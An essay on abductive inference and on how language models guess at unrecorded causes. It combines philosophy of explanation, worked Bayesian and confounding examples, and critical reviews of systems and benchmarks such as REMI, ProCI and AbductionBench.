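# When Language Models Guess at Causes: Abductive Hypotheses from Incomplete Data and When to Act on Them

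## Reasoning from an observation to a cause it does not show

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it if true. A doctor reasons this way when going from symptoms to a disease, and so does someone who finds the kitchen floor wet and suspects the dishwasher. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it when people ask them why something happened.

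A person who is tired every afternoon asks an assistant why. The assistant has the question, perhaps some notes from earlier conversations, and perhaps a few weeks of step counts from a watch, but no blood test and no record of the person's sleep. If it answers that the person sleeps too little, it is giving an inferred cause, which is a cause that a model proposes but that the available data do not record. The answer may well be right, but the person still needs to know how likely it is to be right and whether that is likely enough to act on. Philosophers have argued about inferences of this kind for more than a century, and they have already identified much of what can go wrong with the assistant's answer.

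### Suspecting a cause and accepting one

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term and gave the inference its form in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, part of his Harvard lectures on pragmatism. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C, and sees that C would be "a matter of course" if some hypothesis, A, were true, so they have a reason to suspect A. Here C is the afternoon tiredness, A is short sleep, and the conclusion is only that short sleep is worth suspecting. Peirce wrote that abduction "merely suggests that something may be" (quoted in Cabrera, *Inference to the Best Explanation*). More than one hypothesis can meet this condition. If the person were anaemic (short of healthy red blood cells), tiredness would also be a matter of course, so there would be reason to suspect anaemia too.

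The schema is invalid as deduction. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) identifies its form as the fallacy of affirming the consequent: everything from the bag is white, these balls are white, so these balls came from the bag. Peirce's defence was that a weak argument is still a logical one, provided the reasoner does not overstate its strength. Tiredness alone, for example, justifies saying "you may be short of sleep" but not "you are tired because you are short of sleep". *Abductive Computational Systems* (Sood, Grace and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logicians Dov Gabbay and John Woods call abduction "ignorance-preserving" because the reasoner ends up with a hypothesis and still does not know whether it is true. Gabbay and Woods add that the hypothesis can nonetheless be a reasoned basis for action.

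Peirce described abduction as the one logical operation that introduces new ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema doesn't introduce any, because the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have thought of it before the inference begins. Producing candidate explanations (hypothesis generation) is a different task from judging which of them is best (hypothesis selection).

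Most philosophers since Peirce have written about selecting among hypotheses, which Gilbert Harman named "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. On Harman's account, as Cabrera describes it, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any rival would. This is a much stronger conclusion than Peirce's. In a short list that *Inferring and Explaining* reproduces, Harman counted an explanation as better if it is simpler, is more plausible, explains more, or is less ad hoc. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Harman (1973) later treated causes as a special case of a wider class of "because" statements. For example, a detective infers that the butler's activities explain the footprints, but Harman doubted that the detective also infers that those activities caused the footprints.

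Peter Lipton, who did most to develop the idea, thought its name left out a condition. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) has a reasoner accept the best of the available explanations only "when the best one is sufficiently good". This condition lets the reasoner accept none of them, as scientists sometimes do. Lipton also restored the step of generating explanations, in which background knowledge narrows the possible explanations to a few serious ones. The reasoner then chooses among these in a second step. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same two steps for its survey of abduction in language models.

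### Fitting the facts and being probable

Lipton distinguished two senses of the "best" explanation. The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, while the loveliest is the one that would, if true, give the most understanding. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very probably true but gives almost no understanding. Lipton thought that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that the two overlap a good deal, though imperfectly.

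For the tired person they come apart. Anaemia is a lovely explanation. It has a mechanism (the blood carries less oxygen), and most people who had it badly enough would feel tired. What it lacks is frequency. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, keeps these two considerations separate. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

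$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. $P(E \mid H)$ is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true. The sum underneath runs over all the rival hypotheses and makes the results add up to one. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Here is the calculation for the tired person, with invented figures and on the assumption that exactly one row is true:

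| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of the tiredness | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| Short sleep | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.59 |
| Anything else | 0.57 | 0.2 | 0.114 | 0.33 |

Anaemia fits the observation much better than the other causes, because it makes tiredness nearly certain, while short sleep makes it about 50% likely. But anaemia had a prior probability of only 3%, and the tiredness raises that to just 8%. Short sleep is the most probable cause at 59%, so an assistant that confidently names it to everyone in this position will be wrong about two times in five.

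The last row, which covers other reasons to be tired, is easy to leave out. If the assistant considers only the two named causes, their probabilities must add up to 100%, and the probability of short sleep rises 29 points to 88% without any new information about the person.

Real causes are seldom as mutually exclusive as those in the table. Harman, in *Competition for Evidential Support*, pointed out that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other, and that the principles for deciding which ones compete are obscure. A person can be anaemic and sleep five hours a night. A fuller table would give that combination its own row, and "short sleep is at least part of the cause" would then get a higher probability than "short sleep is the only cause".

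People are not especially good at separating how well an explanation fits from how probable it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), which Igor Douven revised in 2025, describes studies in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event then overestimated how likely the event was. It also cites Tania Lombrozo's 2007 finding that people sometimes grossly overrate simple explanations relative to complicated ones. But in experiments that Douven ran with Jonah Schupbach, explanatory considerations pulled participants away from what Bayes' rule prescribes, and a later analysis found that participants who gave those considerations more weight tended to be more accurate. So explanatory appeal seems to carry some information, at least in some settings.

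Philosophers disagree about whether the quality of an explanation should carry any weight beyond what Bayes' rule already gives it. Bas van Fraassen argued that a probabilistic rule that rewards good explanations is either equivalent to Bayes' rule, and so redundant, or departs from it and lets a bettor arrange a set of wagers on which anyone following the rule is bound to lose money overall. Defenders answer that some such rules may reach the truth faster, which could justify the theoretical loss. Lipton gave explanation the smaller role of helping people choose their priors and likelihoods, since probability theory does not supply them. In the case of the tired person, the arithmetic takes a minute, but the practical difficulty is finding out how common short sleep is.

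### The cause that is not on the list

Van Fraassen's better-known objection concerns how explanations are generated. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, which van Fraassen co-wrote, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) argue that people can choose only among explanations that have occurred to them. Anyone who infers that the best of these is true must also assume that no explanation they missed is as good. Van Fraassen saw no reason to grant that assumption. Without it, even someone who judges explanations flawlessly may end up believing "the best of a bad lot".

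Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, compared inferring that the best available explanation is probably true to knowing that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain and concluding that Jones will win the Olympics. The first of his two replies to this objection is that a reasoner does not need to consider every rival, only a pair of claims of which one must be true, such as "short sleep is the cause" and "short sleep is not the cause". If the reasoner can reliably rank those two, they know whether short sleep is more likely than not to be the cause.

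The second reply is based on background beliefs, the theories scientists already hold and use to rank new ones. If the ranking is reliable, most of these older theories must be at least roughly true. But they were also chosen from whatever candidates people had thought of. So anyone who accepts that scientists rank theories well must also accept that their candidates often include the truth.

Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, holds that neither reply works, and is persuasive about the first. Suppose you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A break-in would explain all of it. "There was no break-in" explains none of it, because it only rules something out. So if a hypothesis and its bare denial are ranked by how well they explain the evidence, the hypothesis always wins, however silly it is. This seems right as a criticism of ranking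 by explanatory merit. It has less force against someone working with probabilities, who can compare 0.59 for the hypothesis with 0.41 for its denial without asking what the denial explains, as long as there is some way to get the denial's probability.

The table's "anything else" row is a catch-all, the possibility that the true cause is none of those listed. Adding it guarantees that the truth is somewhere in the table, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such a hypothesis is hardly informative and that what it predicts is generally unclear. Yet the assistant's confidence in short sleep depends heavily on the 0.2 in this row, a figure about causes it did not name. Raising that figure to 0.5 cuts the posterior of short sleep from 59% to 39%, behind the catch-all at 56%. Lowering it to 0.05 raises the posterior of short sleep to 78%.

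For a common complaint, a survey can get round this problem. If many people who sleep enough and are not anaemic report how often they are tired in the afternoon, their answers give the likelihood for the whole row without anyone having to think of another cause. A one-off event is harder, because no survey can establish how often a particular company's server fails overnight for reasons its engineers have not considered. How bad the lot is therefore varies from one question to the next, largely because background knowledge does. Cabrera's example of background knowledge doing harm is Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in particles, which physicists resisted for about twenty years because everything they accepted implied that light was a wave.

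A catch-all option also helps only if the model chooses it. Abe and colleagues gave four models short puzzles, including 108 in which the right answer was that neither of two hypotheses was a good explanation. GPT-4 got none of those 108 right without worked examples, and Llama-3-70B got 63% right after eight examples. Both models are now old. The test is also harsh, because one of the rejected hypotheses in each of these puzzles followed deductively from the premises, so a model could be marked wrong for a valid deduction.

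*There are No Bad Lots* (2024) considers the objection overblown but accepts its core, that a person can correctly judge which available explanation is best even when none of them is particularly likely. One response is to claim only that one explanation is likelier than another, for example that short sleep is a likelier cause than anaemia. That comparison is safe, but it is often not enough to act on. In Lipton's example, a doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, and knowing only that it is likelier to work than the other drugs does not help much. An action threshold also requires an absolute probability, because it is the probability of a cause above which acting on it should do more good than harm.

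### Coffee, stress and bad sleep

A proposed cause can closely fit a large amount of data and still have no effect on the outcome.

Suppose the tired person has kept a diary of late coffee and bad sleep, and hands it to the assistant. Half of the days are stressful, though the diary does not mention stress. On stressful days the person drinks late coffee 80% of the time and sleeps badly 80% of the time. On calm days both figures are 20%. Within each kind of day the two are independent: coffee makes no difference to sleep. (Real coffee does keep many people awake. The example removes that effect on purpose.) A hundred days then look like this:

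| | Days with late coffee | Bad sleep after coffee | Days without | Bad sleep without coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressful days | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Calm days | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All days | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

The diary contains only the bottom row. Bad sleep follows 68% of days with late coffee and 32% of days without it, so coffee appears to double the risk. But giving up late coffee leaves bad nights at 50%, rather than cutting them to 32% as a causal reading of those figures would predict, because the stressful days are as stressful as before.

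Stress is a confounder, a factor that influences two others and so makes them vary together without either causing the other. A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are events or states and whose arrows run from causes to effects. In this case, one arrow runs from stress to coffee and another from stress to bad sleep, but none runs from coffee to sleep. Giving up coffee removes the first arrow, but stress still causes bad sleep.

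Peirce's schema gives as much reason to suspect stress as late coffee, because if either had spoiled the person's sleep, the pattern in the diary would be a matter of course. Keeping the diary for another year would not help, because those two columns would show the same figures whether coffee raised the risk from 32% to 68% or stress explained the difference.

A third column recording stress would help. On the stressful days in the table, bad sleep follows 32 of the 40 days with coffee and 8 of the 10 without it. That is 80% either way, so the apparent effect of coffee disappears. The other remedy is to change something and observe the result. Lipton's favourite case used both comparison and intervention. Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in the 1840s, wanted to know why women in his hospital were dying of childbed fever, and saw that nearly all the cases came from one of its two maternity wards.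 This difference ruled out every explanation that applied equally to both wards and pointed to the medical students, who examined women in the first ward straight after performing autopsies. Semmelweis had them disinfect their hands, and the fever declined. The tired person could similarly ask why they are tired in the afternoon and not in the morning. A cause that is present all day does not explain the difference without a further explanation involving the time of day.

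### False statements and unsupported ones

Suppose the assistant reads the diary and tells the person that late coffee is ruining their sleep. This is false in the example, but it would be true of a second person with an identical diary whose coffee was to blame. The evidence would be equally weak in both cases. A statement is unsupported when it claims more than the evidence shows. This is a different fault from being false, and either can occur without the other. The first table supports the statement "Short sleep is the most probable of these causes" well, even for the two people in five whose tiredness has some other source.

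Harman described a case of a belief that is true by luck. Mary has good evidence that her friend Nogot owns a Ford, so she concludes that one of her friends owns a Ford. Nogot doesn't own one, but another friend, Havit, does. Mary's conclusion is true and her reasons are respectable, but she doesn't know it, because she inferred it from something false. An assistant can do the same when it correctly tells a user that they are short of sleep but attributes this to coffee, when the cause is a new baby.

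Epistemic overreach occurs when an explanation implies more than the available evidence can justify, whether or not the explanation is false. A reader can look for it in a single answer by comparing the answer with the evidence. Calibration, by contrast, applies to many answers together, because it is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are right. If a calibrated assistant says "59% likely" a thousand times, about 590 of those claims should be true, and checking this requires finding out what the causes actually were.

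## How language models propose causes missing from the data

An ordinary chatbot guesses at a cause in one step, and the user cannot see which parts came from their own data and which from the model's general knowledge. *REMI* (Raman, Aravindh R and Ragav, 2025) describes an assistant that works in separate steps, so we can identify which ones introduce a guess. The assistant gives advice on everyday matters such as sleep, energy and clothes, and the paper's main example is a user who feels drained every afternoon.

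### From a personal graph to a plan

REMI keeps a causal graph for each user. The nodes, such as "late bedtime" or "work stress", come from journals, chat logs and wearable devices, and every arrow has a weight. If a user often reports being tired after a late night, the arrow from late bedtime to fatigue the next day might get a weight of 0.8. If the data suggest a moderate link between work stress and insomnia, that arrow gets 0.5. According to Raman and colleagues, the weight represents "confidence or strength of the causal influence", but these are different, since someone can be almost certain of a weak effect or quite unsure of a strong one. The 0.8 weight also requires only that two things often happen together. By that rule, the diary of late coffee and bad sleep would produce a high weight on the arrow from coffee to bad sleep, although stress explains the whole pattern.

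When the user asks a question, REMI converts the question and every node in its graph into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. It then selects the nodes nearest to the question. If too few events match, REMI prompts a language model for plausible causes from general knowledge, such as "perhaps your diet or hydration is an issue". It adds these guessed causes to the graph as new nodes beside the recorded ones.

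REMI follows arrows from the matching nodes for up to three steps and collects chains that might explain the complaint, such as afternoon caffeine leading to insomnia and then fatigue. If a chain lacks a link, the language model can insert one, so a finished chain can combine recorded data with guesses. For example, the model might infer that late screen time leads to poor sleep for a user who has never recorded any screen time.

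The language model then scores each chain for plausibility. The program temporarily deletes a node, say poor sleep, to see whether another cause, such as lack of exercise, now matters more. Next, the model reviews the chosen causes and simulates whether dealing with them would help. Once there is a draft plan, another deletion test checks whether it covers the causes in the graph.

Raman and colleagues call the resulting causes "rigorously validated". That is too strong because none of these checks adds a new fact about the user. Deleting late coffee from the diary-keeper's graph would remove the bad sleep because an arrow joins them, but we still wouldn't know whether that arrow belongs there. The deletion test can't detect a false arrow, though it is useful for catching a plan that leaves out a cause in the graph.

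Having a model review the work is not much of a safeguard either. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for data on sleep and lifestyle, in which one model proposed causal links and a second confirmed them. The second model also named possible confounders that nobody had recorded, such as depression, which may affect sleep, stress and exercise. A statistical analysis of the data then found every link significant except the one from physical activity to quality of sleep. That doesn't prove exercise has no effect on sleep, and the significant links could also be due to confounding. But two models had agreed on a link that the data did not support, and in REMI a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, both guesses and reviews.

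The last stage turns causes into advice. REMI has a library of plan templates for common goals and fills in the details from the user's graph, so "reduce caffeine" becomes "avoid caffeine after 3 PM". If REMI inferred a cause that does not appear in the user's data, the planner includes the remedy as a "precautionary or experimental" step. This is sensible because an easy, harmless step can be worth taking on a weak guess. REMI then instructs the language model to write the answer and explain each step by the causes it found.

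### An energy dip after decent sleep

The user in the fatigue example is a software engineer and night owl who usually goes to bed at 1 a.m. and averages 5.5 hours of sleep. The log records one night's sleep from 1:30 to 7:00, waking up tired, a foggy spell at 2 p.m., a cappuccino at 3 p.m. and some procrastination. There are also three notes: the user felt tired and unproductive in the afternoon after staying up late, has energy dips between 2 and 4 p.m. "even if I sleep decently", and finds that coffee sometimes helps.

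REMI extracted two causal chains from this. One runs from the note about staying up late to the note about energy dips. The other runs from the energy dips to "Coffee sometimes helps, but not always" and then to the foggy spell. Both are odd. If the dips come even after decent sleep, late nights can't fully explain them, so the note about dips is evidence against the first chain. The second chain places coffee among the causes of the fog, but the user's note describes coffee as a remedy, and the only cup in the log came an hour after the fog.

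The plan starts with a regular bedtime, ideally before midnight, then adds better lunches and hydration, a short activity break at about 1:30 p.m., coffee before 2 p.m. only if needed, and a weekly review. Putting sleep first is defensible, because five and a half hours is short and the user's idea of sleeping decently may be generous. But the plan leaves out the one note that counts against sleep as the cause.

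The log does not mention lunch or hydration. Both are reasonable guesses about anyone who gets tired in the early afternoon, and Raman and colleagues do not say whether they came from a template or from the model. The plan presents them in the same tone as the bedtime. Asking the user what they eat would have removed the need to guess, and Raman and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask questions to fill gaps.

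The plan is also a poor experiment. If the user starts all of it on Monday and feels better by Friday, at least four things could explain the improvement. Changing one thing at a time would take longer but would provide some evidence about the cause.

### What Causal Reasoning Accuracy counts

REMI scored 0.60 out of 1 on this case for what Raman and colleagues call Causal Reasoning Accuracy. The formula is

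$$\text{CRA} = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{sim}(f, R) \ge \tau\right]$$

$F$ is the set of causal factors the system inferred, and $R$ is its answer. The function $\text{sim}$ measures how close a factor's embedding is to the answer's, and the bracket equals 1 if this similarity is at least the threshold $\tau = 0.7$ and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of inferred factors that appear in the answer.

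The true cause is nowhere in the formula. Suppose REMI inferred from the diary that late coffee was ruining the person's sleep, and said so. It would score 1.0 and be wrong. If it inferred coffee but then answered, correctly, that stress was to blame, it would score 0. A good score is also fairly easy to get, since the model that writes the answer has the list of factors in its prompt. (Even the 0.60 is a slight puzzle, because two factors can only give 0, 0.5 or 1. The two chains contain five entries between them, so perhaps three of the five matched.)

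Raman and colleagues evaluated REMI on 28 scenarios. It scored between 0.4 and 0.8 on this measure, and a version without the planner scored between 0.2 and 0.6. An agent that only retrieved the user's records scored 0.0 every time, but it doesn't infer causal factors at all, so its score is not evidence about the quality of its advice. A second measure, the Personalization Salience Score, counts how many items of the user's context appear in the answer. REMI scored 0.85 to 0.92 on it, and the other two scored 0.68 to 0.82.

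Both measures are reasonable tests of whether an answer uses the material behind it. They can't support the conclusion that REMI could "correctly pinpoint causes of issues" in most scenarios, because nobody had established what the causes were. The only other scenario Raman and colleagues describe is a request for help naming a dog, where there is no cause to find. REMI treated this as hypothesis generation too, and produced a sensible five-step plan for choosing a name.

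### Naming a variable that researchers have removed

Scoring a guess about a cause requires knowing the answer. In *Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables*, Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2025) therefore deleted nodes from finished causal graphs and tested whether models could identify them. The eight graphs range from 5 nodes about lung cancer to 37 about monitoring hospital patients. In one illustration, smoking leads to a blank node, which leads to dyspnoea (laboured breathing), and the model has to work out that the blank is bronchitis. The test has over 4,000 questions of this kind, most of them multiple choice.

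In the easiest version of the task, the wrong options were always weather, book sales and movie ratings, according to *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs* (Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2024), an earlier report on the same benchmark. GPT-4 got everything right on most graphs, but, as the researchers suspected, a model can do this by rejecting options from a different topic. So they made a harder version that deletes two nodes and offers both as options, along with the three irrelevant ones. A model that only rejects the irrelevant options still has an even chance of being wrong. GPT-4 and GPT-4o usually chose the right node, while some smaller models struggled on the larger graphs.

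The open-ended version is closest to the tired person's question. The model gets no options and makes five suggestions. One score is the similarity between the embeddings of the best suggestion and the deleted variable. For the other, GPT-4 picks the best suggestion and rates it from 1 to 10. The results give this rating as a fraction of 1. GPT-4o did best, averaging 0.54 for similarity and 0.76 for GPT-4's rating.

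Neither number is a percentage of correct answers. "Shortness of breath" got a similarity of only 0.57 to "dyspnea laboured breathing", which means the same thing, but the judge gave it 9.5 out of 10. The judge gave 7 to "driver's lifestyle" when the missing variable was socioeconomic status, which seems generous, and 2 to "smoking history" when the answer was pollution. Two people with computer science training rated suggestions for three of the small graphs, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.62 and 0.83.

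Both scores also use only the best of the five suggestions. When the missing variable was smoking status, Sheth and colleagues report that the model suggested smoking, alcohol, radiation, poor diet and genetic predisposition, and the last four did not lower its score. The open-ended task therefore tests hypothesis generation, and a good score means that a short list includes something close to the truth. That is valuable because a list may not contain the truth at all, a problem van Fraassen calls the "bad lot". But an assistant that gives the user a single cause also has to choose from the list, and these scores don't measure that choice.

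The models were better at proposing missing mediators, which lie on a path between a cause and its effect, than missing source nodes, which have no arrows coming in. They also did better on nodes with more arrows. This makes sense, because a mediator has neighbours on both sides, while a source can be inferred only from its effects. It is a slight drawback for anyone asking "why", since they often want to know what started the chain. REMI sometimes inserts a link between two recorded events. This is closer to what the models did well than REMI's fallback, which starts from little more than the symptom.

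Sheth and colleagues also tested models on missing confounders, using ten small pieces of larger graphs. GPT-4o scored 0.95 on a graph about proteins in cells, 0.70 on patient monitoring and 0.73 on car insurance. The weakest model scored 0.10 on the protein graph. In another task, up to ten mediators were missing, and the models guessed them one at a time, adding each guess to the graph before making the next. GPT-4o's similarity scores stayed between 0.48 and 0.62, about the same as when only one variable was missing. This method is risky because an early mistake becomes part of the context for every later guess.

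Some of this success may come from memory, since GPT-4o could recite all the variables of six of the eight graphs. Sheth and colleagues argue, with some evidence, that it was not simply reciting them during the test. Telling GPT-4 where a graph came from improved its answers on most graphs, so it had apparently not been drawing fully on its memory before. The judge also gave GPT-4o scores of 0.80 and 0.91 on the two graphs it could not recite in full.

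Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) are more worried in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. Given only a dataset's name, GPT-4 reproduced all the variables of the lung cancer graph and most of those of a graph called Asia, which is also in the missing-variable benchmark. On four newer graphs, it scored at most 0.12 out of 1 at supplying the remaining variables, even when the prompt listed three quarters of the variables. This was a test of recall, and a model can fail it and still suggest sensible causes. A cause remembered from a textbook may be what someone asking why they are tired needs. But an engineer asking why a particular server failed overnight has no textbook graph to rely on, so scores on the classic graphs probably overstate how well a model would do at that task.

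Data can fill some gaps in a model's knowledge. *IRIS* (2025) also deletes variables from known graphs, but checks the proposed replacements against documents and statistics. This approach recovered the deleted variables more often than methods that relied only on documents and the model's knowledge.

### Filling in a confounder for each person

Suppose a model suggests that stress might explain the pattern in the coffee diary. That is a good suggestion, but to separate the effect of stress from that of coffee, the person would need to know which days were stressful, and the diary doesn't record that. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) describes ProCI, a method in which the language model both proposes the missing variable and supplies its values.

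ProCI is meant for questions such as whether job training helps people find work. Each person has two potential outcomes, $Y^1$ with the training and $Y^0$ without it, and the data show only one of them. Standard methods get round this by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics $X$, whether someone received the treatment $T$ is unrelated to their potential outcomes:

$$(Y^1, Y^0) \perp T \mid X$$

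A hidden confounder breaks this assumption, and ProCI tries to restore it by adding columns to $X$:

1. The model reads a description of the data and names one more confounder. For the job-training data, DeepSeek-R1 suggested access to childcare, a criminal record and employment history.
2. The model decides what kind of variable this is, such as a yes/no variable or one that follows a bell curve. It then looks at each person's characteristics, treatment and outcome and sets a distribution for that person, from which the program draws a value. (Asking for the values directly tended to give many people the same one.)
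3. The model guesses the outcome that each person would have had under the other treatment. A statistical test then looks for any remaining dependence between the treatment and the two outcomes, given $X$ and the new column. If it finds some, ProCI returns to step 1.
4. If it finds none, a standard method estimates the effect of the treatment from the enlarged table.

The difficulty is in step 2. Apart from random noise, the new values come entirely from data that were already in the table and from the model's general knowledge. Nobody has found out anything more about the people. The diary shows why this matters. Suppose the model marks days as stressful like this:

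| | Days in the diary | Days marked stressful |
|---|---|---|
| Late coffee, bad sleep | 34 | 32 |
| Late coffee, good sleep | 16 | 8 |
| No late coffee, bad sleep | 16 | 8 |
| No late coffee, good sleep | 34 | 2 |

The marked days have the same counts as the stressful days in the original example, so the apparent effect of coffee vanishes. This is the right result if stress is causing the person's trouble. But if coffee is the cause for someone else with the same diary, nothing in the diary would lead the model to fill in the column differently, and the analysis would wrongly find that coffee has no effect. If the model had instead marked half the days in each row, the apparent effect of coffee would be unchanged, and the diary cannot show which column is right.

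These imputed values can show what the effect would be if the model's assumptions were true, which is useful for seeing how much a conclusion depends on an unmeasured factor. They can't establish that any particular day was stressful or that stress was the cause.

In one of ProCI's examples, the model proposed "transportation access" as a confounder for the job-training data. It then marked all 82 people with no previous earnings as lacking reliable transport and all 68 people with some earnings as having it. Previous earnings were already in the table, so the new column only repeated whether each person had any.

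The test in step 3 has a similar weakness. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the test relies on the model's guesses about the missing one. The justification is that a model's world knowledge potentially covers all the relevant hidden confounders, which is a strong assumption. There is also a theorem that, with enough data, the test gives the same result on imputed values as on real ones. But the proof assumes that the imputed values already closely resemble the real ones in the respects the test measures, which is what needed to be shown. The new columns do carry far more information about treatment and outcome than columns of random numbers, but this is expected because the model is given both while filling them in.

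The better evidence for ProCI comes from data that its estimates can be checked against. The job-training data include a randomised experiment, and a second dataset records outcomes for both twins in 8,244 pairs. The table shows the error in the estimated effect of training on the people who received it, measured on people whose data were not used to fit the estimators.

| Estimator | Without ProCI | With GPT-4o | With DeepSeek-R1 |
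|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| PSM | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| TARNet | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| CFR-Wass | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| ESCFR | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

Across both datasets and all the measures, ProCI with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 did better than the plain estimator in 59 of 80 comparisons, worse in 20, and the same in one, which is a good deal better than chance would suggest. The improvement was not consistent, although *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* describes it that way. With TARNet, for example, GPT-4o's columns more than doubled the error, while DeepSeek-R1's more than halved it. Two further experiments on the job-training data also favour ProCI. Its estimates stayed fairly stable when the researchers hid up to six of the recorded confounders, and in one set-up leaving out the test in step 3 raised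 the error from 0.04 to 0.09.

The invented columns often help, at least on these two datasets. But both are standard benchmarks, and the prompts include the dataset's name, so the models may have been drawing on published analyses of the same data. An analyst with a new dataset would have no randomised experiment to show whether ProCI had made things worse, as it sometimes does. The confounder's name may be more dependable than its invented values, since a training programme that sees "access to childcare" on the list can ask its applicants about it.

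### Whether predicting text can amount to abduction

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models don't perform abduction. A model learns which words tend to follow which, then produces a likely continuation of the user's text. Much of its training text consists of people explaining things, so its output takes the form of an explanation, including "because" and a judgment about which cause is most likely. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention the battery and the thickened oil and then settle on the battery. Floridi and colleagues hold that a mechanic who gave the same answer would be weighing causes, while the model is reproducing the usual pattern of such answers.

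Floridi and colleagues draw on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. On their account, models only discover hypotheses, and don't check them against the world unless someone connects them to other systems that can. Models also often guess where a person might say that more information is needed, a tendency the paper calls "over-abduction". This fits the finding that GPT-4 never picked "neither" in the puzzles where neither hypothesis was a good explanation. It fits REMI too, although its designers deliberately wrote the fallback to produce a guess.

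Some critics think that even comparing models to abductive reasoners is too generous. Floridi and colleagues reply that the comparison is only an analogy, but that the resemblance is systematic because the training text is full of human explanations. Other critics point out that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests. Floridi and colleagues respond that the models may have seen many similar problems, and that small changes to a puzzle can make them fail. Much of their evidence for this comes from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which far stronger models have since replaced. Floridi and colleagues also concede that text contains so much causal knowledge that associations between words are often enough to mimic causal reasoning. They say the hidden reasoning that newer models write out before answering is itself predicted text.

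Floridi and colleagues are persuasive about the danger of mistaking a fluent explanation for a checked one, but less persuasive that no reasoning takes place. A chess program plays chess even though each of its steps is arithmetic, and describing a language model's steps as word prediction likewise doesn't settle whether together they amount to reasoning. Floridi and colleagues also treat any success that depends on added tools as further proof that the model alone can't reason, which makes it hard to see what result from a tool-using assistant could count against their argument.

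Who is right may not matter much to someone who wants to know why they are tired. Under Peirce's schema, they have the same reason to suspect short sleep whether the idea came from a doctor, a neighbour or a language model, and they can test it by sleeping longer for two weeks. Floridi and colleagues come close to accepting this. They allow that a language model's different process may not matter to the content of a hypothesis, but think it may matter to whether anyone is justified in believing it.

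*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proposes a method with a similar division of labour. The language model answers only factual questions about what would happen if somebody intervened, in cases where rival causal graphs imply different answers, and a separate procedure selects the graph. On problems with 7 to 24 variables, this method beat models trained specifically for the task by an average of 24%. The answers about interventions still come from the model, so they are not a substitute for trying the intervention.

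How the model arrived at its guess matters more when nobody can run a test, or when the user has to act before getting the results. The user then has to rely on how often similar guesses have been right, and on whether their own case is close enough to those earlier ones. If Floridi and colleagues are right that models give typical causes for typical effects, models should usually be right about common complaints with common causes. Someone whose tiredness has a rare cause would probably get the same answer as other tired people, and it would sound just as convincing.

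## How often the proposed causes are correct

Usually nobody finds out for certain why a person was tired, so studies of accuracy use cases with a known answer, such as confirmed diagnoses, detective puzzles and computer systems that researchers have broken on purpose. Scores range from zero to above 90%. Some of that variation comes from the choice of model, but much of it depends on whether the model picks a cause from a list or names one itself, and on how it gets its evidence.

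### Picking an explanation and writing one

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and everyday common sense. One of the datasets, ART, gives the beginning and end of a short story. One story begins with the narrator's wife having a public holiday off work and ends with the couple spending a relaxing evening on the couch. The model either picks one of two accounts of what happened in between (they spent the day cycling at a lake, or they had no time to do anything) or writes its own.

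The models were right 84.5% of the time on average when they chose an explanation and 38.2% of the time when they wrote their own. On e-CARE, a dataset of everyday causes and effects, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 47.5%.

Writing an explanation is clearly harder than choosing one, though probably by less than the difference in scores. Guessing is enough to get half of the two-option questions right, which isn't true of written answers. Written answers are also scored more strictly, because another language model, gpt-oss-120b, compares each one with a single reference explanation. If the reference is cycling and the model being tested suggests that the couple spent the day moving furniture, it may get no credit, even though this explains the quiet evening just as well. In e-CARE's original form, the writing task is also different, since the model is given both the cause and the effect and has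 to explain why one leads to the other.

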